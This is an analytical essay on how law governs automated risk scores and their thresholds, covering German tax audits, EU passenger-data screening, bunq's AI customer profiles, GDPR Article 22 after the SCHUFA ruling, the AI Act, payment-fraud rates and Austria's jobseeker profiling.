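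Rules set in advance make it easier to give people notice and reasons, but they don't guarantee a correct result. Australia's Robodebt scheme averaged income by a fixed, repeatable rule and still produced debts that people did not owe. The Finnish requirement that processing rules be based on the applicable law would catch that fault, but it does not help when the law itself is crude or when people can arrange their affairs around it. A claimant just over the British capital limit can qualify by paying off a small debt before applying, while one who does not know the limit, or has no debt to pay, is refused.

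### Choosing which tax returns to check

Evasion is a more serious worry for tax offices. If an office announced that it checks work expenses above €5,000, it could expect many claims for €4,900. Section 88(5) of Germany's Fiscal Code lets tax offices use automated "risk management systems" to judge whether a return needs further investigation. It also forbids them to publish details of these systems where publication could endanger equal and lawful taxation.

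The statute prescribes minimum safeguards around the risk criteria but does not list the criteria themselves. Tax offices must select enough returns at random for a full check by an official. Officials must examine every case the system flags, and must be able to choose other cases for a full check themselves. The offices must also regularly review whether the system meets its aims.

The risk rating affects only how closely an official examines a return. Under section 155(4) of the code, an office can issue an assessment automatically when there is no reason for an official to handle the case, and it calculates the amount from the available figures and the tax law. Taxpayers can bring in an official by writing an explanation in a field of the return provided for this. A false positive causes an honest taxpayer some delay and paperwork, while a false negative lets an incorrect return through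 unread.

According to the audit office of the German state of Rhineland-Palatinate, the law does not let officials confine random checks of income tax returns to the points the system has flagged, because the checks are meant to show what the system misses (Rechnungshof Rheinland-Pfalz, *Risikomanagement bei der Einkommensteuerveranlagung*, 2020). Starting with returns for 2018, the state's tax office cut the share it picks at random from 3% to 2%, the figure in the other states.

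A cut of that size has little effect on how well random checks measure errors. Suppose an office receives 100,000 returns and 5% of them contain an error. Checking a random 3% would normally estimate that rate to within about 0.8 percentage points, and checking 2% to within about one point. Random checks are a weak deterrent whether they cover 3% or 2% of returns. If someone knows the system will pass a false claim that saves them €1,000, the office has a 2% chance of catching it with 2% checked, and the penalty would have to reach €49,000 before such claims stopped paying on average. Most of the deterrence has to come from people not knowing which claims the system will pass.

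That is a decent argument for secrecy, but critics of the draft law disliked the secrecy. Writing for two associations of judges, Lutter and Kreth (2015) objected in *Modernisierung Besteuerungsverfahren* to the combination of secret instructions on groups of cases, fully automated processing and risk systems whose details nobody may publish. They thought this combination moved too much of the legislature's work to the executive. The trade union ver.di also drew attention to the unpublished instructions and checking parameters in its submission on the bill.

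The judges' objection is strongest on the numbers, because parliament required a "sufficient" number of random checks and tax officials decided that 2% was sufficient. It is harder to see how parliament could have enacted the risk criteria, since a statute can fix the procedure around a score much more easily than the score itself. Parliament would have had to publish the criteria, which would help evaders, and amend the act whenever the tax offices revised them.

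### Airline passengers and self-learning systems

The EU legislature tried to specify somewhat more than procedure in its law on air passenger data. Airlines flying into or out of the EU send booking data on every passenger to a national passenger information unit. A 2016 directive lets the unit compare the data with lists of wanted people and with "pre-determined criteria" meant to pick out people who may be involved in terrorism or serious crime. A Belgian human rights association challenged Belgium's version of the law in 2017, and Belgium's Constitutional Court referred ten questions to the Court of Justice of the European Union, according to the latter's press release, *Judgment of the Court in Case C-817/19* (2022).

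In *Ligue des droits humains* (2022), the Court of Justice of the European Union upheld the directive but read it narrowly. It held that the word "pre-determined" rules out machine-learning systems that can change the assessment criteria or their weights without human intervention or review. The court relied partly on the wording, since criteria that a system can change by itself are not determined beforehand.

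The court's other reasons concerned opacity. The directive requires an official to review each match individually before the unit passes it on. If nobody can tell why a program produced the match, that review may become pointless. The passenger may also lose the right to an effective remedy, because it is hard to argue in court that a result was discriminatory without knowing what it was based on.

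The court's reasons apply to more systems than the ban itself does. Read literally, the ban does not cover a model that developers train once and then freeze, because such a model does not rewrite its own criteria. But a frozen model can be just as opaque as one that keeps learning, and the court's concern about remedies would apply equally to it. Verfassungsblog (2023) calls the exact scope of the prohibition debatable. The Dutch student-grant profile, with its published multiplication table, would avoid the opacity objection on either reading. A large model that staff retrain every year would fall outside the ban on the literal reading, but might well fall within it if the ban also covers opaque models.

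The judgment also requires the criteria to target people whom the authorities might reasonably suspect, and to take account of circumstances that point away from suspicion as well as towards it. The criteria may draw on how somebody prepares for and makes a journey, but not on characteristics such as ethnic origin, religion or health. Even neutrally worded criteria are prohibited if they put people with those characteristics at a particular disadvantage. The units must review the criteria regularly, partly to reduce false positives.

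In 2018 and 2019, individual review showed that at least five in six of the people identified by the automated checks were false positives. These figures include matches against wanted lists, so they do not show how accurate the criteria were alone. At most 17% of matches held up, well below the 30% to 42% probability that American judges, on average, gave for reasonable suspicion. The court still accepted the system because it had identified some passengers who did pose a risk, but said that its suitability depends essentially on the human check. Units may not pass on a match if the review leaves no reasonable suspicion, and the authorities that receive a match may not base a decision with serious effects on the automated result alone.

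Authorities may still withhold the criteria from a passenger during the administrative procedure, as long as the passenger can understand enough about how they work to decide whether to sue. Once the case is in court, the judges must be able to examine the criteria and how the programs apply them, and so must the passenger, except where state security is under threat. This is a workable compromise for rules that people could use to avoid being flagged, though it helps only passengers who find out that they were flagged and can afford to go to court.

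### An open duty and a standard customer

Banks also search for unknown suspects, under a law that sets far fewer fixed rules. The Dutch anti-money-laundering act requires a bank to establish the purpose and intended nature of its relationship with each customer, and to monitor whether the customer's transactions fit. The online bank bunq did this for private customers without asking each one what the account was for. It assigned new customers a "regular user profile" that it had built with data analysis and artificial intelligence. Allen & Overy's *Bunq decision leaves room for financial institutions to tailor Customer Due Diligence* gives the example of a person aged 18 to 60 who makes up to 150 payments a month and holds no more than €10,000. If a customer's behaviour stopped fitting the profile, bunq asked questions and changed the profile where necessary.

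De Nederlandsche Bank (DNB), the Dutch central bank and banking supervisor, did not accept this as customer due diligence. In 2018 it had required bunq to screen customers in advance by a fixed set of rules, according to Silicon Canals' *Amsterdam's bunq wins AML appeal against DNB*, and in July 2019 it formally instructed the bank to change its practice. According to Bird & Bird's *New technologies in customer due diligence and transaction monitoring allowed*, DNB argued that bunq had obtained no specific information from the customer and was assuming a purpose, which it established only later by watching the payments. DNB also argued that a bank that gives all its private customers the same profile cannot tell which transactions are unusual for each customer.

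The Trade and Industry Appeals Tribunal, the highest Dutch court for economic administrative law, rejected both arguments on 18 October 2022. The act requires the information so that the bank can assess the risk a customer poses, and a well-reasoned assumption can be enough for that. Vixio's *'A Historic Day'* (2022) quotes the tribunal as saying that the law "does not prescribe exactly how banks must screen their customers". The objection to bunq's monitoring also failed, because it rested on the objection to the profile. DNB had also not shown why bunq needed to question existing business customers again when bunq already held information about them.

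But the tribunal upheld other parts of the instruction. bunq had failed to investigate the source of customers' funds, and its procedures for politically exposed persons, people whose prominent public positions carry a risk of corruption, were inadequate. Allen & Overy list only these two breaches. DNB's *Response to Tribunal ruling in bunq case* (2022) adds a third, a breach of the duty to identify a customer's ultimate beneficial owner, the person who really owns or controls a company. So does its *Besluit tot het opleggen van een bestuurlijke boete aan bunq B.V* (2025), which fined bunq over its monitoring of customers in 2021 and 2022. Being free to choose its methods did not excuse bunq from making the required inquiries.

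The headline of DutchNews' *Bunq can use AI to check for money laundering, court rules* (2022) is fair, but the ruling is narrower than it suggests. The tribunal found that bunq had explained its method in detail and that DNB had not proved it unlawful. It did not find that the profile catches more money launderers than a questionnaire does.

bunq's own case against questionnaires was that they amount to asking people whether they are fraudsters. Lying on a form is certainly easy. However, 150 payments and €10,000 are fixed cut-offs too, even if statistics produced them, and a launderer who learned of them could stay inside. The advantage of bunq's approach is that the bank can move the limits when behaviour changes, without waiting for a regulator or a parliament.

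The openness of the duty also creates uncertainty for banks. In Kaplow's terms the duty is a standard, so its content becomes clear only when somebody judges what the bank did. For the more than three years between DNB's instruction and the final ruling, bunq could not be sure whether its system was lawful. Under fixed rules, it would have known on the first day. Customers get little notice under either approach, because they cannot work out which payments will lead to questions from an act that sets out what banks must find out.

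### How the AI Act classifies scores

The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence from 2024, sorts AI systems by their use and imposes duties such as logging and human oversight on uses it calls high-risk. It does not require an agency to replace a score with a rule. Software that only carries out rules written by people is not meant to count as AI under the Act, so a Finnish agency's processing rules would normally fall outside it.

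Annex III of the Act lists the high-risk uses. Its entry on public benefits covers systems that authorities use to evaluate eligibility for essential benefits and services, or to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim them. The entry on credit covers systems that evaluate people's creditworthiness or establish their credit score, except those used to detect financial fraud.

| Use of the model | Position under the AI Act |
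|---|---|
| A bank scores a loan applicant's creditworthiness | High-risk |
| A bank looks for fraudulent payments | Excepted from the credit entry |
| A benefit agency uses a score to cut or reclaim a benefit | High-risk |
| A benefit agency uses a score only to pick claims for a check | Arguable |
| A tax office picks returns in administrative proceedings | Not high-risk as law enforcement |
| A police force profiles people while investigating crimes | High-risk, where the law permits it at all |

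The fraud exception is part of the credit entry, and a recital, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, refers to fraud "in the offering of financial services". A benefit agency would therefore struggle to use the exception for a model that stops benefits. The agency might instead argue that a model which only selects claims for checking does not evaluate eligibility. If that argument fails, the Act exempts Annex III systems that do only preparatory work, but not if they profile people, and scoring an individual claimant for fraud is almost certainly profiling. Paul, Weiss' *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus* reports that the European Commission has published draft guidelines on high-risk classification. The guidelines may eventually settle some of these borderline cases.

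One argument for the exception is that other laws already require financial firms to look for fraud. Another is that duties designed for loan decisions may not suit a system that has to react to a payment within seconds. But the exception depends more on the type of institution than on the harm. A bank that wrongly freezes the account holding somebody's wages can leave them as unable to pay the rent as an agency that wrongly suspends their benefit. Yet only the agency's model would count as high-risk, even if the two worked identically.

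The Act also bans social scoring, which roughly means rating people on their behaviour or personal characteristics and then treating them badly in an unrelated context, or more harshly than their behaviour warrants. The ban does not cover most scores. *Scoring EU citizen in the AI era* points out that the ban was never meant to stop all scoring of Europeans, and that credit scoring, insurance pricing and assessments of the risk of reoffending are classed as high-risk rather than banned.

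The AI Act's high-risk duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026 but have been postponed. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* reports that the amending regulation took effect on 27 July 2026 and moved the date for the uses in Annex III to 2 December 2027. AI built into regulated products such as medical devices has until 2 August 2028. Digital Watch's *Council compromise text advances EU AI Act changes* attributes the delay to late technical standards and national supervisory arrangements, which made compliance more burdensome than expected. Until December 2027, a benefit agency in the EU that scores its claimants must comply with national administrative law and data protection law, but not with the Act's requirements for high-risk systems.

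## When does the score itself count as the decision, and what must the person be told?

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is the main limit that EU data protection law places on automated scoring. It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision that is based solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly serious effects on them. The EU's highest court reads this as a ban in principle, so an organisation can break it even if nobody complains.

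The ban does not apply to decisions that are necessary for a contract with the person, authorised by law, or based on the person's explicit consent. An organisation that relies on a contract or consent must at least let the person give their view, contest the decision and have a human intervene. A law that authorises automated decisions must include its own suitable safeguards. The GDPR's preamble gives monitoring for fraud and tax evasion as an example of what such a law may permit.

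Article 22 is easy to apply when one organisation calculates the score and acts on it. It is harder when one company produces the score and another refuses the customer, because each can say that the other made the decision.

### A refused loan in Germany

SCHUFA, a private German credit agency, sells lenders estimates of how likely people are to repay. It assigns each person to a group with similar characteristics and predicts that they will behave as the group has. According to the EU Court of Justice's judgment in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), a lender refused a loan to a woman, OQ, after SCHUFA had supplied negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA what data it held on her and told it to erase entries she said were wrong.

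SCHUFA told OQ her score (85.96%, according to Verfassungsblog's *To Score Is to Decide*, 2023) and described its method in broad terms. It withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It added that its customers, not SCHUFA, made the decisions.

A high credit score usually means low risk, unlike a high fraud score, so lenders refuse people whose scores are too low. If OQ's score of 85.96% was a calibrated probability of repayment, then under the cost formula, refusing everyone with that score is cheaper only if a bad loan costs the lender at least six times as much as turning away a good customer. That may well be true of lending, but OQ could not argue about it because she didn't know the lender's threshold or which facts had produced her score.

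OQ complained to the data protection authority of the state of Hesse in October 2018. The authority rejected her complaint in June 2020, and she appealed to the administrative court in Wiesbaden. That court asked the Court of Justice whether SCHUFA's calculation was itself an automated decision.

Article 22 applies only to a decision that rests solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly significant effects. SCHUFA's scoring was plainly automated. The court read "decision" broadly, partly because the preamble states that a decision may include a "measure", and held that the term can include calculating a probability. To assess the effects, it relied on the Wiesbaden court's finding that banks almost always refuse a loan when the score is too low.

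The court also wanted to close a gap in protection. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA would not have to explain to OQ the logic behind its scores. The bank might have to, but it generally does not know how SCHUFA reached the number. The court therefore held that producing a score is itself an automated decision when a third party "draws strongly" on it to make, carry out or end a contract with the person.

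Such scoring is now unlawful unless one of the exceptions applies. The Wiesbaden court had serious doubts about whether German law provided one, since the relevant section regulates the use of a score but not its production. Noguera (2024), in *Case C-634/21, OQ v. Land Hessen (C.J.E.U.)*, points out that a bank employee made the final decision on OQ's loan, and that companies had generally assumed Article 22 did not apply when a human was involved at the end of the process. After the ruling, the employee's involvement does not exempt the agency that produced the score from Article 22, whatever test of meaningful human involvement applies to the bank.

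### How strong is "strongly"?

The ruling sets no figure, but its phrase "almost all cases" suggests measuring the share of low scores that end in refusal. If 200 applicants score below a lender's threshold and it refuses 190 of them, the share is 95%, which would surely count as "almost all".

But that figure means little without a comparison. A lender that refuses 95% of all applicants would have the same figure even if it never looked at the scores. If the lender refuses only 80 of the 800 applicants above the threshold, or 10%, the score looks far more important. Even then, the lender might have refused many of the people with low scores because of their income or debt, since they tend to earn less and owe more.

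A fairer test compares applicants just below the threshold with applicants just above it, because the two groups are otherwise much alike. If the lender refuses 36 of the 40 applicants within one point below the threshold (90%) and 6 of the 40 within one point above it (15%), most of the difference is probably due to the score. This test needs the lender's records, which neither the applicant nor the credit agency has, so in practice a regulator or a court would have to obtain them.

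A lender's reliance on the score should be judged by how it treats people with low scores, not by how often it follows the score overall. A lender might refuse all 200 low scorers and also refuse 400 of the 800 high scorers because of their incomes. It would have followed the score in only 600 of 1,000 cases, which looks like weak reliance, even though a low score led to refusal every time. The finding in OQ's case concerned only people with insufficient scores, and they are the ones who need the protection.

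Where the line falls between 95% and, say, 60% remains open. The judgment also refers to a score that plays "a determining role", and a court could find that a score does so at well under 95% if refusals rose sharply at the threshold.

It is easier to show that an agency relies on a score when the score only selects cases for a check, as the French family-benefits score does, because the agency may check nearly everyone above the threshold. The dispute is then about how seriously the check affects the person. A one-day delay to a benefit advance is unlikely to be "similarly significant" to a refused loan, but suspending someone's benefit until the check is finished very likely is.

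### Producers who do not set the threshold

The main criticism of the ruling is that SCHUFA's legal position now depends on what its customers do. Verfassungsblog points out that the same score could count as a decision at a bank that uses it as the only criterion, but not at a bank that treats it as one factor among several. The score's producer may have to inform people before it processes their data, when it cannot yet know how every buyer will use the result. Those buyers can include landlords, employers and insurers as well as banks.

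The article suggests treating every credit agency score as a decision, whatever the buyer does with it. It cites the US Fair Credit Reporting Act, which requires agencies to disclose credit scores and the key factors that lowered them to consumers for a reasonable fee, regardless of how anyone later uses the scores.

That would give producers certainty, but it follows the American arrangement only in part. The US act requires disclosure and does not ban scoring, whereas under Article 22 a score that counts as a decision is unlawful unless an exception applies. Applying the ban to every score would cover some that barely influence anyone. It would be simpler to require all agencies to explain their scores and to keep the ban for scores that largely determine the outcome.

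A credit agency sells its score for lending decisions and can ask in the contract how the bank will use it. This weakens the complaint about control, even though the bank chooses the threshold. Only the agency can explain the score, but the applicant still has to ask the bank why it refuses people at 86% and not at 80%.

### Trade secrets and the right to an explanation

The Court of Justice considered SCHUFA's other defence, trade secrecy, in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22) in February 2025. A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet. The GDPR entitles people in such cases to "meaningful information about the logic involved", and lawyers had long argued over whether this meant a general description of the system or an explanation of the individual result.

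The court held that the company must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied to the customer's data. The explanation must be concise and intelligible, so neither a complex formula nor a detailed list of every step in the calculation is enough. The court suggested that the company could meet this requirement by telling customers how much the result would have changed if their data had been different.

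Trade secrecy does not automatically override this right. A company that believes the explanation would reveal a secret must give the disputed information to the regulator or the court, which weighs the company's interests against the customer's and decides what the customer may see. National law cannot replace this case-by-case decision with a blanket exemption for trade secrets. SCHUFA's answer to OQ, which gave a score and a broad outline of the method, would probably not satisfy the right to an explanation.

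Explaining an individual score reveals fewer trade secrets than companies tend to suggest. An applicant who learns that an unpaid bill lowered their score by three points learns very little about the formula. A competitor would need a great many such explanations to reconstruct the model.

### Attempts to loosen Article 22

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed to amend the GDPR as part of its Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU digital law. The proposal replaced the right in Article 22 not to be subject to automated decisions with a statement of when organisations may make them. It also made the contract exception easier to use. For example, a bank could argue that automation was necessary for a loan contract even if an employee could have made the same decision.

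This second change matters more than the rewording. An employee could nearly always read a loan application, so automation is hardly ever necessary in the strict sense. Under the Commission's version, the exception would cover much of consumer lending, although customers would keep the right to human intervention. The exception would help banks more clearly than SCHUFA, because SCHUFA has no contract with the people it scores.

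The Council of the EU, which represents the member states' governments, at first dropped the idea. EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, welcomed this in *The Digital Omnibus* (2026), published in March, but still called for the whole package to be rejected. The Council's later drafts kept the right but accepted much of the practical loosening. Its *Explanatory Note* (2026), from April, presents a text that keeps the ban with limited exceptions but adds a recital on contracts. In the Council's May draft, *Digital Omnibus* (2026), that recital states that a decision may be automated even though a human could also have made it.

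EU governments agreed their negotiating position on the Digital Omnibus on 21 October 2026, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). Four days later, Rijo (2026) reported in *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks* that the European Parliament had no position yet. Negotiations can start once it does, according to White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*. A joint draft from two parliamentary committees largely kept the safeguards on automated decisions proposed in an earlier draft, according to MLex's *Data intermediation, Data Act expanded in EU lawmakers' Digital Omnibus draft report* (2026). In the meantime, Article 22 keeps its original wording, and the SCHUFA ruling still governs it.

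The same package could make explanations harder to obtain, because people get them through access requests. The Commission wanted to let organisations refuse requests made for purposes other than data protection. That might include requests from borrowers who mainly want to overturn a loan refusal, or from workers in a dispute over pay. Turki (2026), in *Workplace Data Abuses Could Soon Be Harder to Uncover*, gives the example of Uber drivers who used access requests to defend their rights, and reports a European Trade Union Institute study that finds the package weakens the data protection rights of all workers in the EU. The Council of the EU's May draft is narrower, because it requires the organisation to show that the person making the request had an abusive intention, such as by offering to withdraw it in return for some benefit.

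In the United Kingdom, the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 of the UK GDPR with new provisions that took effect in February 2026. Organisations may now generally make significant decisions without meaningful human involvement, but they must tell people about such decisions and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Restrictions like those in the old Article 22 remain mainly for decisions that use sensitive data, such as health or ethnic origin.

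The act creates a list of "recognised legitimate interests", including the detection of crime, for which an organisation can use personal data without weighing its interests against the person's. An organisation that relies on this list, for example to score people for fraud, must not make a significant decision about them by automated means alone.

The SCHUFA ruling does not bind British courts, because it came after Brexit. The act does require anyone judging whether human involvement was meaningful to consider how far the decision was reached through profiling. This resembles asking how strongly a bank draws on a score, but it applies only to the bank, not to the credit agency.

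### Which refusals come with reasons

Article 86 of Europe's AI Act adds a right to an explanation for people seriously affected by a decision that an organisation based on a high-risk AI system. They can ask the organisation for a clear account of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The right covers most of the high-risk systems listed in Annex III and applies even when a human made the final choice, so it reaches many cases that Article 22 misses. But it doesn't cover banks' fraud detection, which is not on the high-risk list. Because the high-risk rules have been postponed, people will probably get little use from the right before December 2027.

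In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing rule, Regulation B, entitle applicants who are refused credit to the specific principal reasons. The regulation expressly rules out failure to reach a qualifying score as an explanation. In a 2022 circular, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau took the view that lenders cannot excuse vague reasons by pointing to the complexity of their algorithms. An agency can easily withdraw a circular, but the requirement for specific reasons is in the regulation itself.

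| Law | Which decisions it covers | What the person can get |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Articles 15 and 22 | Solely automated, with serious effects | How the organisation used their data to reach the result |
| AI Act, Article 86 | Based on a listed high-risk system, with serious effects | The system's role and the main elements of the decision |
| UK 2025 Act | Significant, without meaningful human involvement | Information about the decision, and a way to contest it |
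| US credit law | Refusals of credit, automated or not | The specific principal reasons |

The American duty is the most practical of these for borrowers, because they do not have to prove that a computer made the decision before asking why. But a borrower given a reason such as "balances too high" does not learn how much too high they were, or whether lower balances would have made any difference.

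### One refusal, explained

A useful explanation needs the score, the threshold, the main factors and the changes that would have altered the result. An invented lender's letter might read:

> We refused your application for a loan of €8,000 because a credit agency put the chance that you would repay on time at 86%, and we lend at 90% or above. Two things lowered your score most. The agency's records show an unpaid phone bill of €64 from March, which lowered your score by 3 points. Your credit card balances are at 92% of their limits, which lowered it by 2 points compared with balances below half. Without the unpaid bill and with the lower card balances, your score would have been 91% and we would have approved the loan, but either change alone would not have been enough. If the phone bill is not yours, or you have paid it, you can ask the agency to correct its records and we will score your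 application again. You can also ask a member of our lending staff to reconsider, and send them anything you want them to take into account.

The applicant can check the €64 against a bank statement, which nobody can do with a bare score of 86%. The letter also prevents wasted effort, since paying the bill alone would not have been enough. It separates complaints about an error in the phone record, which go to the credit agency, from complaints that 90% is too strict, which go to the lender.

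Neither company could have written this letter alone, because the agency knows the factors and the lender knows the threshold.

The promise of approval at 91% in such a letter holds only while the model and the threshold stay the same, so the lender should say how long it will honour the promise. Usually, many combinations of changes would have reversed a refusal, and whoever writes the letter chooses which to mention. It makes sense to start with those the applicant can act on. But if age or address was a main factor, the letter should say so even if the applicant can't change it, because it may be grounds for a discrimination claim.

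### When an explanation would help a criminal

A benefit agency could not safely tell everyone it suspects of fraud what would have kept their score below the threshold, because some would use the information to avoid detection. Tax offices keep their risk criteria secret for the same reason. Suppose a claimant's bank account appears on forty other claims, and the agency tells them that fewer than three would have kept the score below the threshold. An organised fraudster would then open more accounts and spread the claims across them.

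Borrowers can also act on what they learn, but often in ways lenders welcome. Someone who pays an old bill and reduces their card debt has probably become a safer customer, whereas a fraudster who spreads payments over more accounts is just as fraudulent and harder to find. The case for secrecy is strong only where people can easily change the signal without changing the fact behind it, so it hardly justifies hiding a person's recorded income from them.

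An agency can often tell claimants what would clear them without revealing what made it suspicious. For example, it might ask for proof that the bank account is theirs. An honest claimant can send a bank statement, while someone running forty false claims learns only that the agency asks for this proof. The request doesn't explain the suspicion, but it gives an honest person most of what they need.

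Money-laundering law can forbid even a partial answer. When a bank suspects that money comes from crime, it must file a suspicious activity report with the authorities, and "tipping off" rules forbid it to let the customer know. In the UK, bank staff who disclose a report in a way likely to prejudice an investigation face up to two years in prison. US federal law and EU law contain similar bans. These bans exist because a launderer who hears about a report can move the money and destroy the records before anyone investigates.

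Secrecy about reports also affects customers the bank has not reported. If a bank explained every blocked payment except those it had reported, customers would soon learn that a missing explanation meant they had been reported. It is therefore safest for the bank to give everyone the same vague answer, including people whose payments it blocked because of an ordinary error. A false positive is then very hard to correct, because the customer who could point out the mistake does not know what it is.

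An EU regulation that applies from July 2027 is meant to limit this. It lets customers obtain an explanation of a bank's automated decision to turn them away or end the relationship, and challenge that decision, except in relation to a suspicious activity report. This should help customers with no report against them. But if a bank closes an account after a report, it will find it hard to explain why without hinting at the report.

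When a person cannot be given the information, someone else can examine it on their behalf. The Court of Justice took this approach to trade secrets and to the criteria for screening air passengers, which judges may examine even when the passenger may not. The British watchdog that inspected the DWP model did something similar, but it examined the model's risk factors, not any one claimant's score. EU law on police data comes closer to what an individual needs, because someone who is refused access to their police file can ask the data protection authority to check it for them. The authority may be able to tell them only that it has made the check, but it can order the police to correct an error that the person never sees.

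## Who may set the threshold?

The cost formula gives an organisation a threshold once somebody has decided how bad each kind of error is. Whoever decides this needs the authority to accept more of one error in exchange for less of the other, enough knowledge to foresee the effects, and no strong interest in a particular answer. None of the obvious candidates meets all three requirements.

| Candidate | Authority | Knows most about | Conflict of interest |
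|---|---|---|---|
| Legislature | Can change the law itself | What voters will accept | Fraud makes headlines more often than wrongful flags |
| Regulator | Whatever a statute gives it | How firms compare | Takes the blame for fraud, relies on the industry for data |
| Head or board | Runs the organisation within the law | Budgets, staffing and past cases | Has its own costs and targets to meet |
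| Vendor | Only what its contract allows | How the model behaves | Wants its product to look good |
| Front-line staff | Individual cases | Facts missing from the data | Each flag adds to their work |
| Affected public | Can vote, respond to consultations and sue | What a wrongful flag costs | Nobody wants to be flagged, fraudsters included |

Legislatures have the best claim to decide how much harm to honest people is acceptable, but a fixed score threshold in a statute would work badly because every retraining of the model would change the law's effect without a vote. Kentucky's legislature partly avoided this problem by tying default bail decisions to risk categories, though somebody else then had to decide which scores counted as low.

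A vendor has no public authority, but it can end up setting the threshold if its software arrives with a suggested value that the agency never changes. The agency has then adopted the vendor's judgment of how serious each kind of error is. Front-line staff can also change the threshold in practice without changing the software. If reviewers can see the scores and are so short of time that they clear every case below 0.8 without reading it, the working threshold is 0.8, even if the board approved a different one.

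The people affected know how much harm a fortnight without benefits does, which agencies find hardest to estimate. But they are hard to consult, because honest claimants don't know in advance that the model will flag them.

### A limit on payment fraud

Under European payment rules, banks and other payment firms must normally apply strong customer authentication, which means checking at least two independent proofs of identity, such as a password and a code sent to a phone. Article 18 of the EU's technical standards (*Transaction risk analysis*) lets a firm skip this check for an online payment that its own monitoring rates as low-risk. Regulators require the firm to combine factors such as spending history and location into a score for each payment, but the firm chooses the threshold for low risk.

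In return, the firm has to keep its fraud rate at or below a reference rate. The European Commission's *Annex to the Commission Delegated Regulation* (2017) sets these rates:

| Size of payment | Cards | Credit transfers |
|---|---|---|
| Up to €100 | 0.13% | 0.015% |
| Up to €250 | 0.06% | 0.01% |
| Up to €500 | 0.01% | 0.005% |

The next article, *Calculation of fraud rates*, defines the rate as the value of fraudulent remote payments, including any the firm recovers, divided by the value of all remote payments of the same type. A firm that handles €100 million of online card payments can have up to €130,000 of fraud and still skip the check on payments up to €100. To skip it on payments up to €500, it must keep fraud to €10,000. A strict limit makes sense for larger payments because each missed fraud costs more. However, someone who submitted a question to the European Banking Authority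 (EBA), which drafted the standards, objected that few firms would qualify for the higher bands if the rate covered all their payments.

Payments that skip the check can have a fraud rate above the limit, because the calculation also includes payments that customers authenticated, which should have less fraud. Suppose the firm authenticates €60 million of its €100 million in payments and has €30,000 of fraud on that part. It can then have €100,000 of fraud on the remaining €40 million, a rate of 0.25%, and still meet the 0.13% limit.

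The rates also limit only the fraud a firm lets through, not the number of honest customers it bothers or turns away. That is reasonable when the firm asks the customer to type in a code, but less so when it refuses the payment outright, because a firm can easily keep its fraud rate low by refusing every doubtful payment.

The evidence behind the numbers was thin. In *PSD2 RTS*, Sweeney (2019) reports using the EU's access-to-documents rules to ask the EBA for all the data it had evaluated. The EBA sent an email exchange with Commission staff and pointed to its final report, where it had explained that it set the rates below what the industry was then achieving. When Sweeney pressed the point, the EBA confirmed that "no other data was evaluated". One email mentioned an attempt to obtain a fraud rate from Amazon, but the EBA received no reply at the time. A regulator can see across a whole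 market only if it collects the data, but the EBA set a demanding target first and planned to review it once firms had reported their fraud.

The Commission's 2023 proposal for a new EU Payment Services Regulation leaves exemptions from authentication to technical standards that the EBA drafts, as the current law does. The rates are therefore unlikely to be put to a vote under the new regulation, on which Parliament and the Council reached a provisional agreement in November 2025. Firms keep using the 2017 rates until new standards replace them.

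### A signature in New York

New York's Department of Financial Services sets no permitted error rate for the systems that banks use to detect money laundering. Its Part 504 rule leaves the thresholds to each bank and regulates how the bank chooses and maintains them. According to a summary by the analytics company CRISIL, the bank's main duties are to document its monitoring parameters, test the system end to end, record changes to rules and thresholds, and keep analysing whether its controls are reasonable and effective.

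Since April 2018, the board or a senior officer has also had to certify each year that the programme complies, as Recor (2021) explains in *Understanding the New DFS Part 504 Regulations*. If the board certifies, every director signs, according to WilmerHale's *NYDFS Issues Final Rule Requiring Certification of Compliance with AML Transaction Monitoring* (2016). The *Redline of proposed vs final rule* shows that the department first wanted a certificate from a senior officer and later added the option of a board resolution.

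The certificate lets a regulator identify who stood behind a threshold in a given year, but it does much less to ensure that the threshold is a good one. The signatories certify compliance to the best of their knowledge, and a director can do so honestly without knowing why the threshold is set at one value and not another. Two banks with similar customers could choose very different thresholds and both comply. The rule also gives customers no say, although they suffer when a bank wrongly suspects them.

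The department's draft rule went further, restricting changes that banks made because they lacked the resources to review alerts. The final rule dropped this restriction, which WilmerHale notes would have prevented banks from adjusting their systems in response to large numbers of false positives. The restriction had a sensible aim, since a bank saves money by raising its threshold while the laundering it misses harms society. But it would also have wasted investigators' time by keeping banks from fixing badly tuned systems. The department instead relies on documentation and on its power to punish banks for thresholds they cannot justify.

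### Austria's two cut-offs

Austria's public employment service, the AMS, set its own thresholds for sorting jobseekers. Its model predicted their chances of finding unsubsidised work from characteristics such as age, gender, education, health and work history. *Algorithmic Profiling of Job Seekers in Austria* (Allhutter, Cech and colleagues, 2020) describes the two cut-offs. People with more than a 66% chance of working for at least three months in the next seven went into a high group. People with less than a 25% chance of working for at least six months in the next two years went into a low group. Everyone else went into a middle group.

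Under the plan described in *Statistical Profiling as a Targeting Tool* (Eppel, Huemer and colleagues, 2025), a person's group would determine how much help they got. The middle group would receive the most intensive counselling and full access to training, wage subsidies and job-creation schemes. The high group would lose most of the costly measures, because the AMS expected these people to find work anyway. The low group would mainly get cheaper counselling from an outside provider. Advisers could move people between groups, but if they did not, the difference between a score of 24% and 26% could decide whether the AMS paid for a long course.

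The AMS and Synthesis Forschung, the company that built the model, explained the 66% and 25% cut-offs differently. Synthesis Forschung wrote that they maximised the sum of the share of successful jobseekers the model correctly identified and the share of unsuccessful ones it correctly identified. AMS (2019), in a letter to the digital rights group epicenter.works, said it had tested several cut-offs and found that predictions were right more than 75% of the time in the top and bottom thirds of the range, but grew less accurate towards 50%. It therefore placed the cut-offs so that doubtful cases would fall into the middle group, which got the most help.

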